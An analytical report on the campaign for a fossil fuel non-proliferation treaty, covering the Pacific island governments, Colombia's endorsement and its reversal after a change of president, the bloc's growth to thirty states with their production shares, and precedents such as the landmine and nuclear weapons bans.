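Activists also took wording from ministers. PICAN's short paper *Just and Equitable Transition Away from Fossil Fuels* asks governments to appoint an energy commissioner, join the Beyond Oil and Gas Alliance, endorse the treaty and take part in the World Court case. All four requests are in the ministers' Port Vila Call, which the paper cites. So few people were involved that it's often impossible to tell who had an idea first.

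The campaign's help is easier to see at the Pacific Islands Forum. The campaign had a press officer in the Cook Islands for the leaders' meeting and wrote a memo comparing the final text with what ministers had discussed throughout the year. A small foreign ministry would struggle to produce such an analysis overnight.

Pacific governments had issued the Suva Declaration and considered a draft treaty before Berman's organisation existed. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that campaigners led the effort. The campaign acknowledges that the governments came first, and now describes the idea of a treaty as "born in the Pacific". It gave governments a name, a set of clauses and some staff for a demand they had already made.

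The World Court case also began with activists. Law students in Vanuatu proposed it in 2019. The government then adopted the idea as its own policy and won a unanimous vote at the General Assembly.

### Why did it work in the Pacific first?

Visible harm can't explain why governments that faced much the same seas and weather took different positions. The cyclones gave the Port Vila meeting its urgency, and ministers could point to the damage outside. But Vurobaravu and Natano had called for a treaty months earlier, and the Forum's leaders weakened the Call only eight months after the storms.

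Vanuatu's moral standing helped with audiences abroad. The campaign described it as the country most at risk from natural disasters and as carbon negative, meaning that its land absorbs more greenhouse gas than the country emits. Vanuatu had not grown rich on fossil fuels, so nobody could accuse Vurobaravu of hypocrisy for asking others to give them up. His government had also grown used to leading coalitions much larger than Vanuatu.

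Much of that practice came from joint diplomacy. *Ki Mua*, a paper on the just transition in the Pacific, places the Port Vila Call in a sequence after the Paris Agreement's 1.5°C limit and the World Court resolution. In both earlier cases, small states asked for something that larger ones thought unrealistic, and got it. Those successes would have made a fossil fuel treaty seem less far-fetched in Port Vila than in most capitals.

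Fossil fuel production most clearly separates the countries in the region that support the treaty from those that don't. None of the six governments behind the Call extracts coal, oil or gas on any significant scale, so the treaty's first two pillars would cost them no export income. Papua New Guinea, which sells gas, was not among the campaign's twelve supporters in March 2024, although it had been willing to back the Call at the Melanesian summit. Like the six, it has cyclones, low-lying islands and a long record in the same climate alliances. Australia, which has far more to lose, resisted hardest.

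Having no fossil fuel exports to give up was not enough to make a country join. Kiribati has none, and its former president Anote Tong had called for an end to new coal mines in 2015, but it was also missing from the list of twelve. Tong had left office in 2016. Vanuatu, by contrast, had Regenvanu, who pushed the treaty through one regional meeting after another. Political leadership mattered here, and a country can lose it when a politician leaves office. Fossil fuel producers sometimes join too, as Timor-Leste did in 2023, although it depends largely on oil and gas revenue.

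All this made the Pacific a good but limited place to start. The six countries behind the Call have just over two million people between them. Niue, with fewer than 2,000, is not a UN member, though it can join treaties. In a tally of supporting governments, each country counts as much as a large producer would, and the campaign could present itself as the ally of the countries with most at stake. But their signatures would barely change world production of coal, oil and gas.

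### Islands that run on diesel

These countries extract almost no fossil fuel but buy a lot of it. PINA's *Pacific declaration urges end to age of fossil fuels* (2026) describes the region as "highly dependent on imported liquid fuels" for electricity. Diesel generators still supplied most of the power in Vanuatu and Tuvalu when their leaders called for a treaty. The boats and aircraft that connect islands hundreds of kilometres apart also need fuel and are harder to replace than a power station.

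An effective treaty would make fuel more expensive, at least for a while. The economists who proposed a producers' treaty in 2019 expected importing countries to resist it for that reason. The island governments are asking for a policy that could raise their own fuel bills before they have the solar panels and batteries to replace the fuel, so the funding clauses in the Port Vila Call matter greatly to its signatories. They said they would phase out fossil fuels "as soon as possible", but RNZ noted that they needed international partners to pay for it.

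An international energy crisis raised prices in 2026 and hit the islands especially hard, according to Greenpeace Australia Pacific's *Pacific leaders summit highlights dangers of fossil fuel dependence* (2026), and several declared states of emergency. Ministers and officials met in Port Vila again that April and adopted the Tassiriki Call, named after a suburb of the city. They presented the crisis as a reason to leave fossil fuels faster, and solar power does protect a country's electricity supply from diesel prices. But the crisis also showed how vulnerable importers are if oil becomes scarce before the alternatives arrive.

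The Tassiriki Call is firmer than its predecessor. According to *Pacific Nations Launch Landmark Declaration For A Fossil Fuel Free Pacific* (2026), a campaign release published by Scoop, governments called for "urgent negotiation and adoption" of a treaty and agreed to promote it together at regional and international meetings, including the 2027 conference in Tuvalu. They wanted all countries to stop fossil fuel exploration and expansion, with developed countries moving first, and warned against using carbon capture to justify more drilling. They also planned a taskforce of governments to continue the work.

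Six governments launched it. Vanuatu, Tuvalu and Fiji had also been among the six that signed the Port Vila Call, while Samoa, Palau and the Federated States of Micronesia were new. The release did not list the other three signatories, Tonga, Niue and Solomon Islands. Three years after the first Call, the participants were still asking for grants that would not add to their debts. Maina Talia, Tuvalu's climate minister, told the meeting that the region could not reach its renewable energy targets without "real finance", delivered quickly and without bureaucratic delays, according to Fiji Global News (2026).

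## Why did Colombia join, and what changed when its government did?

In December 2023 Colombia became the first large coal exporter to call for a fossil fuel treaty. Its president, Gustavo Petro, had already stopped awarding new exploration contracts and wanted other producers to stop too. He stopped the contracts and called for the treaty on his own authority, and Congress put neither into law. His successor, Abelardo de la Espriella, took office in August 2026 promising more oil and gas, and by November Colombia had left the Santa Marta coalition it had helped to found. The available sources do not establish whether it has also dropped its support for the treaty.

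### A country with something to give up

Petro announced the endorsement on 2 December 2023 at COP28 in Dubai. The leaders of Tuvalu, Timor-Leste, and Antigua and Barbuda appeared with him, and the governments said they would seek a negotiating mandate, according to the Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative (2023). In a statement the Initiative published, Tuvalu's prime minister, Kausea Natano, said the bloc now had ten nations, including "a major producer of coal and oil".

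Most of the other nine countries were small islands that extracted little or no fossil fuel. Timor-Leste depended on oil and gas, but its industry was much smaller than Colombia's. Colombia ranks sixth in the world for coal exports and fourth in Latin America for oil exports, according to *Colombia as a Leader in Climate and Energy Policy* (2026), from the German foreign policy institute SWP. In 2023, coal and crude oil brought in about 35% of its export income and 10% of government revenue, though they made up only around 4% of the economy. Giving them up would hurt the budget and the supply of foreign currency much more than the 4% suggests. It would also hurt two northern departments, Cesar and La Guajira, where coal pays for many of the jobs and much of the municipal budget.

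Ending Colombia's fossil fuel production would have made little difference to world supply. Climate Home News' *Colombia's new president Gustavo Petro* put the country's share of the world's coal, oil and gas at around 1% in 2022, and other exporters could have replaced much of that. The endorsement mattered more because support from a middle-income country that relied partly on coal income weakened the charges that the island governments had little to give up and that the campaign wanted poorer countries to stay poor.

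### Petro's reasons

Petro, a former guerrilla and Colombia's first left-wing president, described the decision in Dubai as a choice between "fossil capital and life". He admitted that many Colombians would ask why their president was committing economic suicide in a country that depended on oil and coal. He answered that the treaty would help prevent "omnicide", the death of everything.

How much Colombia would lose by giving up fossil fuel exports depends on how long other countries would have kept buying them. Mining Weekly's *How coal giant Colombia is trying to wean its economy* described the endorsement as an attempt to escape an economic trap, in which Colombia would still rely on the dirtiest fuels after its customers had stopped buying them. SWP cites an estimate that Colombia could lose more than $88 billion in output by 2050, or about 27% of its 2019 GDP, if it fails to prepare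 for falling demand. If that total is cumulative, it averages roughly 1% of 2019 GDP a year. The prospect of falling demand is a good reason to diversify, but it doesn't show that Colombia should stop looking for oil before its rivals do.

A treaty would have made stopping cheaper for Colombia, because its competitors would have had to cut their output too. In endorsing the proposal, Petro's government also had the more immediate aim of influencing the COP28 negotiations, according to the environment ministry's announcement, *Colombia leads Latin America* (MinAmbiente, 2023).

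The campaign was only partly responsible for Petro's support. He had promised to stop issuing oil and gas exploration licences when he ran for president in 2022, according to Dialogue Earth, over a year before he endorsed the treaty. As with the Pacific governments, the campaign gave a name and an international setting to a policy he already wanted.

### What happened at home

The government stopped awarding new exploration contracts for coal, oil and gas but left existing ones in force. Companies could keep extracting under 381 production contracts, by Dialogue Earth's count, and Ecopetrol, the state oil company, went on developing a large gas discovery off the Caribbean coast with Brazil's Petrobras. Natano had described Colombia as "ready to leave their fossil fuel reserves in the ground", which overstated what Petro was doing.

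Officials began planning the transition in late 2022 with a national consultation that led to a "Roadmap for a Just Energy Transition". The national development plan for 2022–2026 added programmes for electric transport, energy efficiency and "energy communities", local groups that generate their own renewable power. Solar grew fastest, from roughly 1.5% of Colombia's installed generating capacity in 2022 to around 9% in 2024 (Michigan Public, 2025). *Colombia after Petro* (Könneke, 2026) reports that the country had more than 4.6 gigawatts of solar and wind by July 2026.

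But generating solar power in Colombia does not replace income from coal exports. The country already got about two-thirds of its electricity from hydropower, and electricity supplied only 18% of the energy that consumers and businesses used in 2024. Oil met around 90% of transport's energy needs. SWP found that the possible substitutes for coal income, such as tourism and green hydrogen, were too scattered to replace it soon. Large wind farms in La Guajira, which could at least have brought jobs to a coal region, ran into grid bottlenecks and conflicts with the Indigenous Wayúu over land and the sharing of benefits.

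Petro's government also struggled to carry out its own plan. Könneke, who studies climate diplomacy, blames frequent staff changes, too many reforms at once, and a roadmap without clear responsibilities or a reliable budget. Wokuri and Soto-Hernandez (2026), in *Breaking free from fossil fuels is urgent but hard*, add political opposition, institutional inertia and the state's dependence on fossil fuel revenue. That dependence was particularly awkward because the government needed money to replace an industry that was one of its main sources of revenue.

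Foreign governments could have eased this, but they offered little of the money Colombia needed. Colombia listed transition projects requiring $40 billion. Germany pledged up to €200 million under a climate partnership, and the EU committed at least €106 million for 2021–2027. Together, these come to less than 1% of the $40 billion, though European lenders also provided loans.

### Gas shortages, investors and the budget

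Fabio Arjona, De la Espriella's environment minister, argued in November 2026 that Petro's limits on gas development had contributed to shortages and led some industries to switch to dirtier fuels, according to AsiaOne. He argued that more gas would protect energy security and cut emissions.

The lack of new exploration contracts is unlikely to explain the present shortage, because a company that wins a contract usually needs several years to find gas, test it and build the pipes. A contract signed in late 2022 would probably not have supplied any gas by 2026. The lack of new contracts could more plausibly cause a shortage in the 2030s. By SWP's figures, Colombia's proven gas reserves would last about 5.9 years and its oil reserves 7.2 years, and a country that signs no new contracts has fewer chances to find more.

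In early 2023 Petro's energy ministry, then under Irene Vélez Torres, replied that existing contracts could cover gas demand until 2037. The 2037 date depended on counting gas that companies had not yet shown they could extract profitably. By the end of Petro's term Colombia was importing gas, so his critics had the stronger argument, even if they exaggerated how quickly new licences would have helped.

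Investors and rating agencies also disliked the halt. SWP says it raised Colombia's cost of capital just when the country needed to borrow for new industries. But Colombia's deficit and debt were growing too, which gave lenders other reasons to worry.

Miners and oil workers objected more directly. When the Santa Marta conference opened in April 2026, members of a mining union protested outside with signs that included "More oil, less Petro" (Newsday, 2026). Petro's government described its approach as gradual, and the 381 contracts support that description. But even a gradual transition would leave coal miners in Cesar needing other work, and the government had no convincing answer about what that work would be.

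### A president's decision, without a law

Petro could endorse the proposal without anyone's permission because Colombia's president conducts foreign policy. MinAmbiente described the endorsement as evidence of the "political will of the Government of Change", Petro's name for his administration. Colombia can ratify a treaty only after Congress approves it and the Constitutional Court reviews it, but there was no treaty text for Congress to consider.

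Congress did not pass a ban on new exploration, which would have given the policy behind the endorsement a legal basis. Petro's attempts to outlaw fracking also failed. Dialogue Earth warned before the election that a successor could easily undo many of his administration's environmental changes because it had made them by decree.

Petro had known of a stricter model, the Beyond Oil and Gas Alliance. Climate Home News explained in 2022 that full membership would have required Colombia to put its halt on expansion into law and set an end date for all production. Colombia instead became a "Friend" of the alliance, a looser form of membership.

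Colombia's experience with the nuclear weapons ban shows that a later government can revive a treaty its predecessor did not ratify. Colombia signed the ban in 2018, in the last days of Juan Manuel Santos's presidency. The next president, the right-wing Iván Duque, did not ratify it. The signature still stood when Petro took office, and Congress approved ratification in 2025, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor. A speech in Dubai is much harder for a later government to revive, because it leaves no document to ratify.

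### From Santa Marta to the exit

Colombia helped the campaign most by bringing countries together. At COP30 in November 2025, it helped lead around 80 countries that wanted a global roadmap away from fossil fuels, and announced that it would co-host the first international conference on the subject with the Netherlands. It also launched the Belém Declaration on a just transition, for which Tethys lists 24 supporting countries, including Australia. In *Government of Colombia Announces First International Conference*, Fossil Fuel Treaty welcomed the conference plan as a chance to turn support into action. The conference met in Santa Marta in April 2026. Parolin (2026), in *Colombia gets ball rolling on fossil fuel shift talks*, calculated that the countries present accounted for about a fifth of the world's oil production and a third of its oil consumption, far more than the treaty bloc did.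 The countries present made no new commitments to phase out fossil fuels.

Petro could not run again because Colombian presidents serve a single term. On 21 June, less than two months after the conference, De la Espriella narrowly beat Iván Cepeda, the candidate of Petro's coalition. Surma (2026), in *A Trump Ally's Rise in Colombia*, reported that De la Espriella had promised to expand oil, gas and mining. SWP calls him a "law and order" candidate, so few voters are likely to have had the treaty in mind. His victory still ended the presidency's support for it.

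He took office on 7 August and promised to revive the oil and gas sector and restore Ecopetrol, according to ABC News' *Colombia's new president signals energy policy shift, backs oil and gas* (2026). *Colombia’s new president wants to revive oil and gas sector* (Perozo, 2026) reported that by the start of September he had pledged to revoke the ban on new exploration licences. Arjona had already called the Santa Marta conference an "absolute waste of time", according to Changemakr's *Santa Marta coalition tested as co-chair Colombia turns back to fossil fuels*.

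The new government's position was less uniform than those remarks imply. According to ABC News' *Outgoing Colombia minister warns climate gains could be at risk* (2026), Arjona, a marine biologist, defended fracking only under strict controls and said it should stay out of national parks and the high-altitude wetlands that supply much of Colombia's water. Susana Muhamad, Petro's former environment minister, still considered fracking the most dangerous of the new president's proposals. She argued in Equator's *In Evil Hour* that it would make Colombia even more dependent on fossil fuels.

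Colombia's departure from the Santa Marta coalition became public in November, when Ireland's climate department confirmed it and added, "This process is bigger than any one country." Ireland was about to take over the coalition's leadership with Tuvalu. Colombia's environment ministry and presidential office did not answer journalists' questions about the withdrawal, according to AsiaOne.

### Is Colombia still one of the thirty?

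Ireland's confirmation covered only the Santa Marta coalition, and a country can leave that without leaving the treaty bloc.

The campaign's figures also do not show whether Colombia is still counted in the bloc. The campaign put the bloc's size at "25+ nations" on its COP31 page in early November and at thirty "Global South nations" in its closing statement on 22 November. On 23 November, Könneke listed support for the treaty among Colombia's actions under Petro but did not mention the country's status since then.

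De la Espriella announces some withdrawals publicly. In October he said on social media that Colombia was leaving the Hague Group and giving up its co-presidency, according to El País' *Colombia se retira como estado miembro y copresidente* (2026). The group is a coalition of governments seeking legal and diplomatic action against Israel over Gaza. His silence about the treaty might therefore mean that he has not withdrawn from it. But his government also said nothing about Santa Marta, from which it had withdrawn. He may also see no need to cancel a non-binding statement.

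There is no formal process for withdrawing an endorsement. A government that loses interest in a campaign can simply stop sending anyone to meetings, whereas a state that leaves a treaty normally notifies whoever keeps the official text, and the date is recorded. If the thirty governments do include Colombia, then probably no more than twenty-nine are still working on a treaty. Colombia was the largest fossil fuel producer the campaign had publicly recruited by mid-2026.

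### What would have lasted longer?

A law against new exploration would have helped most, because De la Espriella would have had to win a vote in Congress before issuing licences. The congressional elections of March 2026 left no party or bloc able to govern alone. These divisions could have protected a ban, though they had also made it hard for Petro to pass one.

Colombia's new president could promise a reversal within weeks. A law could also have been reversed, but probably not as quickly. New Zealand's parliament banned new offshore oil and gas exploration in 2018, and a later parliament repealed the ban in 2025, but the new government needed well over a year to do it, in public and against organised opposition.

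The Beyond Oil and Gas Alliance requires a law for full membership, and when it launched in 2021 its members produced just 0.2% of the world's oil. If the treaty campaign had also required a law, it would not have had Colombia as a supporter in 2023, and the Santa Marta conference might not have happened. A campaign that accepts a president's endorsement can recruit bigger producers sooner, but it has to expect some of them to leave. That tradeoff seems reasonable for a young campaign, provided it does not treat the endorsement as a lasting decision by the country.

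Money and local support might have mattered as much as law. A ban that had brought new employers to Cesar and La Guajira would have had defenders there, whichever party held the presidency. Petro made such support harder to win by tying the policy so closely to himself. SWP concludes that his personal, populist style drew attention to the reforms but strengthened resistance and made a coalition harder to build. Petro's opponents had a reason to oppose the transition even if they cared little about oil.

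Petro also left some of the plan's commitments to a successor who might not want them. In the climate plan that Colombia sent to the UN in September 2025, his government promised an inventory of fossil fuel subsidies by 2027 and a published roadmap for phasing out fossil fuels by 2029, both after his term ended. In March 2026, five months before he left office, he announced that he would begin withdrawing Colombia from the system that lets foreign investors seek compensation from governments in international arbitration. This could have made it cheaper to restrict drilling, but he had left himself little time to complete the withdrawal.

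### What survived

The conference series survived because it did not depend on Colombia staying in charge. Delegates in Santa Marta knew two months before the run-off that Tuvalu would host the next meeting with Irish support. Dunne (2026) describes rotating chairs and secretariats as a way to keep the process going through elections in *What change of power in Colombia could mean for world’s fossil-fuel transition*. The treaty bloc has also kept growing since Petro left.

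The campaign kept its ties with Colombian officials after Colombia left the coalition. Muhamad became the campaign's special envoy to governments. Vélez Torres, who was environment minister during the Santa Marta conference, was listed as the conference's former co-chair on the programme of a campaign event at COP31, which took place after Colombia had left. She can still tell other producer states how Colombia joined, though she no longer represents a producer state herself.

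At home, the solar farms, wind farms and electric buses are still running. SWP expects them to keep expanding under De la Espriella, but more slowly and mainly for energy security. Colombia's goal of carbon neutrality by 2050 has already survived one change of president, from Duque to Petro. Duque's government adopted it in 2021, and Congress wrote it into law that year. The law covers emissions, which Colombia can cut without limiting its coal exports.

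## How did the group grow to thirty states, and who is still missing?

The bloc took more than three years to reach eighteen governments, then added twelve in about seven months. The newest members include Kenya, Ghana and Nepal, which have far more people than the island states that started the bloc. But none of the largest fossil fuel producers has joined, and the members whose names are public extract only about 1% of the world's coal, oil and gas. Most of that comes from Colombia, which may no longer take part.

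### Every announcement since 2022

Most governments joined at a summit or on a festival stage. The table gives the earliest date for each, with the campaign's running count.

| Date | Government | Occasion | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September 2022 | Vanuatu | Speech to the UN General Assembly | 1 |
| 8 November 2022 | Tuvalu | COP27, Egypt | 2 |
| 17 March 2023 | Fiji, Niue, Solomon Islands, Tonga | Port Vila Call | 6 |
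| September 2023 | Antigua and Barbuda, Timor-Leste | Global Citizen Festival, New York | 8 |
| 2 December 2023 | Colombia | COP28, Dubai | 9 |
| By 3 December 2023 | Palau | COP28 | 10 |
| December 2023 | Samoa | COP28 | 11 |
| By 11 December 2023 | Nauru | COP28 | 12 |
| 27 May 2024 | Marshall Islands | UN conference on small island states, Antigua | 13 |
| September 2024 | Federated States of Micronesia | UN General Assembly | 14 |
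| December 2024 | The Bahamas, Pakistan | News report | 16 |
| 19 June 2025 | Saint Kitts and Nevis | Campaign announcement | 17 |
| November 2025 | Cambodia | COP30, Brazil | 18 |
| By 18 November 2026 | Ghana, Guatemala, Kenya, Nepal, Panama, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and six others | Count announced at COP31, Turkey | 30 |

The last row is incomplete. Scoop published a campaign release in April 2026 that still put the total at eighteen countries, so twelve must have joined by November if none left. Anadolu Ajansı named six of them, which leaves six unidentified, or seven if the campaign has dropped Colombia.

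Some of the earlier dates are also uncertain. The table follows the campaign in dating four governments' support to the Port Vila Call, though ministers' remarks at the time suggest that some committed later. Tuvalu's prime minister counted ten nations on the day Colombia joined, which is correct only if he included Palau, but EnviroNews Nigeria's *COP28* lists Colombia among the nine nations that Palau joined. The Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative later wrote that fourteen states had "joined forces" at the small islands conference of May 2024, but according to Global Voices' *At UN SIDS4, Caribbean and Pacific nations reinforce call to negotiate* (2024), the Marshall Islands became the thirteenth there.

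Pakistan's status was unclear from the start. The Guardian's *Pakistan and Bahamas join push for global pact* reported that both countries had joined the bloc, but described the Bahamas as the fifteenth nation to "fully endorse" the treaty. That wording suggests Pakistan's support was weaker, though the campaign still counted Pakistan.

The Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative counts Niue among the thirty nations and also lists its government among 199 subnational supporters.

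### What does joining require?

The Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative says members of the bloc support the treaty's three pillars and encourage other states to join. Members do not have to stop issuing drilling licences, pass a law or pay into a fund. Governments can endorse the proposal through an online form on the campaign's homepage, next to the forms for businesses and individuals.

The campaign has described membership in several ways. In 2023 it described governments as "calling for" a treaty. The Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative's *Governments* lists eighteen countries as "participating in diplomatic discussions" about one, which a government could do before deciding whether to support it. By COP31 the campaign described the thirty as "developing" a treaty. All three descriptions could fit a government that sends an official to the same meetings.

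In early November 2026 the campaign held a briefing for ministers beside the Commonwealth summit in Antigua and Barbuda. Ghana's foreign minister, Samuel Ablakwa, said there that the proposal "deserved serious consideration" and asked for debt restructuring, cheap loans and an accessible fund for clean energy, according to The Voice St. Lucia's *Fossil Fuel Treaty Proposal Gains Momentum as Commonwealth Ministers Consider Just Transition* (2026). Saint Vincent's foreign minister also attended, and within two weeks both countries were on the list of new members. Only a year earlier, Ghana had agreed in principle to extend the licences for its two main offshore oil projects to 2040.

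Other countries were involved for longer before joining. At COP30, ministers from ten "like-minded" countries sat in on a meeting with the bloc's seventeen members, as Basu reported, and a speaker from Nepal took part. Kenya, Nepal and Panama had also supported the Belém Declaration, a softer statement on a just transition that Colombia launched at the same summit, according to Tethys. All three were in the bloc a year later. Meetings and declarations that required little commitment seem to have been a step towards membership, although governments already interested in a treaty would also be the most likely to take part.

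Kenya might be the exception to the weak record of local endorsements. All 47 of its counties are on the campaign's subnational list, and they probably account for much of the list's growth in 2026. It is unclear whether the counties influenced the national government or both responded to the same lobbying.

### How much coal, oil and gas do the members extract?

The calculation below uses rounded 2024 output figures and covers the 24 publicly named members. Pakistan (mostly gas) and Ghana (mostly oil) account for almost all of those members' production outside Colombia.

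| Fuel | World | Colombia | Other named members | Share with Colombia | Share without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil, million barrels a day | 97 | 0.78 | 0.2 | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Gas, billion cubic metres | 4,100 | 11 | 31 | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Coal, million tonnes | 9,200 | 60 | 20 | 0.9% | 0.2% |

Colombia's 0.78 million barrels and the other named members' 0.2 million make up 1.0% of the 97 million total. Without Colombia, the oil share is 0.2%. When all three fuels are converted to energy content, the combined share is roughly 1% with Colombia and a third of 1% without it. The six unnamed members could raise these shares, but the campaign would surely have advertised a major producer.

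If the members stopped production alone, world consumption would fall by even less than these shares, because other producers would replace part of the lost supply. Researchers at the Stockholm Environment Institute estimate that each barrel of oil left in the ground lowers world consumption by 0.2 to 0.6 barrels. If every named member closed all its wells, world oil consumption would fall by 0.2% to 0.6%. Without Colombia, the fall would be about 0.1% at most.

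The bloc looks much bigger by population. The named members have around 470 million people, more than half of them in Pakistan. Kenya, Colombia, Ghana and Nepal are the next most populous.

The countries that have not joined produce nearly all the world's fossil fuels. The United States, Saudi Arabia and Russia together pump more than 40% of the world's oil, and the United States, Russia and Iran produce nearly half its gas. China mines just over half of all coal, and China, India and Indonesia together mine more than 70%. No European government has joined either. South Africa, whose head of delegation attended the briefing in Antigua, would be a major addition because it mines around 235 million tonnes of coal a year, about three times as much as all the named members combined.

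Critics can fairly object that most members are promising to give up fossil fuel production they don't have. The campaign's best reply is that the treaty's first pillar, a ban on new projects, concerns countries that have not started producing. Kenya has been preparing to produce its first commercial oil, in Turkana County, and Timor-Leste wants to develop a large offshore gas field, so the ban would be a real sacrifice for them. Importers would also pay more for fuel if the treaty worked, and countries without an industry to protect usually have to act first. These are reasonable arguments for a treaty that members have ratified, but for now belonging to the bloc does not prevent Kenya from opening its oil field.

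### COP31: words without members

The talks in Antalya showed that many governments will ask for language on fossil fuels without wanting a treaty. On 20 November, two days before the talks ended, ministers and envoys from 23 countries asked the presidency to put "transitioning away from fossil fuels" back into the main decision, according to Carbon Brief's *23 countries call for COP31 cover text to include ‘transition away’* (2026). Stientje van Veldhoven, the Dutch climate minister, spoke for the group, which included Germany, Britain, Brazil and Indonesia. Panama, Tuvalu, Vanuatu and the Marshall Islands, which belong to the bloc, also took part. Indonesia alone mines about 9% of the world's coal, so the group produces far more fossil fuel than the bloc does.

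Panama had taken the hardest line. It would rather go home without an agreement than accept a bad one, according to Berwyn (2026) in *Tensions Flare Over Fossil Fuels at UN Climate Talks*. At the event where the campaign announced its thirty members, Panama's environment minister, Juan Carlos Navarro, said the world was a hostage of the "oil mafia" and had fallen in love with its kidnappers.

As Panama had wished, the parties failed to adopt a cover decision, the summit's overarching text, for the first time since Copenhagen in 2009. The Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative objected to the final draft's promotion of carbon capture. It also complained that the EU was blocking progress on finance, quoting the EU's climate commissioner, Wopke Hoekstra, as saying that talk of "new fresh money is dead in the water". It dismissed the national roadmaps that European governments brought to Antalya because,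 by its analysis, they contained almost no new policy.

That dispute probably explains Europe's absence from the bloc better than any disagreement about coal. European governments wanted a stated commitment, while the bloc's members want someone to pay for the transition, and a treaty would have to arrange the funding.

The consensus rule also makes it hard to know who the opponents are, because countries don't have to show their positions as they would in a vote. After COP30, its presidency described countries as split "80 for and 80 against" on a fossil fuel roadmap. Carbon Brief then examined a leaked list of supposed opponents. Manjeet Dhakal, lead adviser to the chair of the least developed countries, said it was "not correct" that the group had opposed the idea, and pointed out that some members, including Nepal, had supported it.

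### What did the landmine and nuclear bans achieve?

Alex Rafalowicz, who directs the initiative, told Dialogue Earth at COP30 that the UN's rules of procedure were "too difficult to advance on something like this". He cited the 1997 landmine ban, which governments negotiated outside the UN after talks within it failed.

States had first tried to restrict landmines through a UN convention on conventional weapons, whose members decide by consensus. In May 1996 they agreed on limits but no ban. That October, Canada hosted fifty supportive governments in Ottawa, and its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by inviting everyone back to sign a ban before the end of 1997. The final negotiations, in Oslo, allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for the Korean peninsula, and stayed out when it didn't get them. In December 1997, 122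 states signed.

Russia, China and India stayed out too, but the treaty's members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the legal trade in mines has almost ended. For years the United States also moved towards the ban without joining. But Russia has since laid mines across Ukraine, the United States agreed in November 2024 to send Ukraine some of its own, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states began leaving the treaty. So the campaign's claim that the United States gave up these mines without joining is weak.

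The nuclear ban avoided the consensus rule in a different way, through a majority vote in the UN General Assembly to open negotiations. In July 2017, 122 states adopted the treaty, though all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the talks. It entered into force in January 2021 and now has more than seventy members. None of the nuclear powers has scrapped a warhead because of it. Supporters point to the smaller but real achievement of getting some pension funds and banks to stop investing in companies that make nuclear weapons.

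Pakistan, the bloc's largest member by population, has joined neither treaty. It has nuclear weapons and keeps landmines.

Both bans are easier cases than oil in one important way. When a country stops pumping oil, the price rises and its rivals gain, but nobody earns more from making landmines when Belgium destroys its own. The campaign's other example, the 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is closer to oil because it dealt with industrial products that people bought every day. But the main producers were part of that treaty from the beginning. It could enter into force only after countries accounting for at least two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, and it restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

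The Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative's *Åland joins more than 200 subnational governments* cites an older precedent, the 1856 agreement by Britain, France and Russia to demilitarise Åland. These islands, which now govern themselves within Finland, endorsed the treaty proposal in December 2026. The great powers were the parties to the 1856 agreement, so the example doesn't help a campaign that plans to begin without them.

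### Who could give the bloc a mandate?

The bloc's officials and ministers met during COP31, but on 3 December the campaign still reported thirty members and no mandate. It hopes to make progress at the second conference of the Santa Marta process, which Tuvalu and Ireland will host in July 2027.

Landmine campaigners got their mandate from Axworthy's invitation, which set a goal and a deadline. Negotiators of the nuclear ban got theirs from a General Assembly resolution that set the purpose and dates of the talks. The bloc would likewise need to agree on what the treaty will cover, who will host the talks, how delegates will make decisions and when they will finish. The voting rule matters most because, if the bloc adopts consensus out of habit, any producer that joins late can block the text, which is the problem the members left the UN to escape.

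The Santa Marta conference can't easily supply the mandate. Beltran (2026), in *Yes, There Is Some Global Action on Phasing Out Fossil Fuels*, describes its 57 participating countries as working on a roadmap for winding down fossil fuels, but many of them have never backed a treaty. Ireland, the co-host, is not in the bloc, although five Irish councils have endorsed the proposal. In Antalya, Fiji's climate minister, Lynda Tabuya, presented the treaty and the conferences as helping to carry out the Paris Agreement rather than competing with it, which may reassure the Europeans.

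The bloc is more likely to announce its own mandate in Tuvalu, as a smaller group within the larger meeting, which it could do with thirty members. Bringing a treaty into force would be harder if it followed the two weapons bans, which needed forty and fifty ratifications. A fossil fuel treaty could set a lower threshold, but one that needed only twenty small producers to enter into force would put little pressure on oil companies.

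The first conference also left out some of the most important countries. Colombia's environment minister reportedly said organisers had not invited China, Russia or the United States because they lacked the necessary "spirit". Jariwal, an Indian climate lawyer, told the International Bar Association that the coalition's value would depend on delivery and on "whether it can widen participation over time". He nevertheless thought the treaty idea had "genuine merit".

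### Could a treaty without the big producers work?

*Pathways to an International Agreement to Leave Fossil Fuels in the Ground*, a 2022 article by Harro van Asselt and Peter Newell, compares two models. In a club, a few willing governments agree on rules for one fuel or activity and offer members some benefit that outsiders don't get. The other model is like a conventional environmental treaty, open to all countries, with different duties for rich and poor ones. For each model, van Asselt and Newell ask who would take part, where members would meet, what rules they would follow and what would persuade countries to join. They judged that clubs were the most likely start and that pressure for a broader agreement would build over time.

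The bloc doesn't fit either model well. It is as small as a club, but it wants a treaty on all three fuels and has little to offer a producer that joins. The "Journey Fund", which ministers discussed at COP30, could give producers a reason to join if members had special access to it. But most members are poor countries hoping to receive money from it, and the governments that could finance it are outside the bloc.

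Research on distributive conflict, meaning struggles over who gains and who loses from a policy, is more pessimistic. Coal, oil and gas companies can pay lobbyists and support friendly candidates. They have power even when they do neither, because governments depend on them for jobs, taxes and export earnings. On this analysis, a supply treaty can cut production directly only if all the major producers join and stay, accept deep cuts, and face strong enforcement.

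The bloc currently meets none of these conditions, and they are hard to meet together. Deep cuts and strict penalties give producers reasons to stay away, while a treaty mild enough for Saudi Arabia to join might not reduce anything. Colombia's change of government is an early warning that members may not stay. Ralph Regenvanu, Vanuatu's climate minister, seems to accept part of this. He cited the weapons treaties as precedents at COP30, but also said the bloc needed "all the big emitters to work and to join us", according to the Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative.

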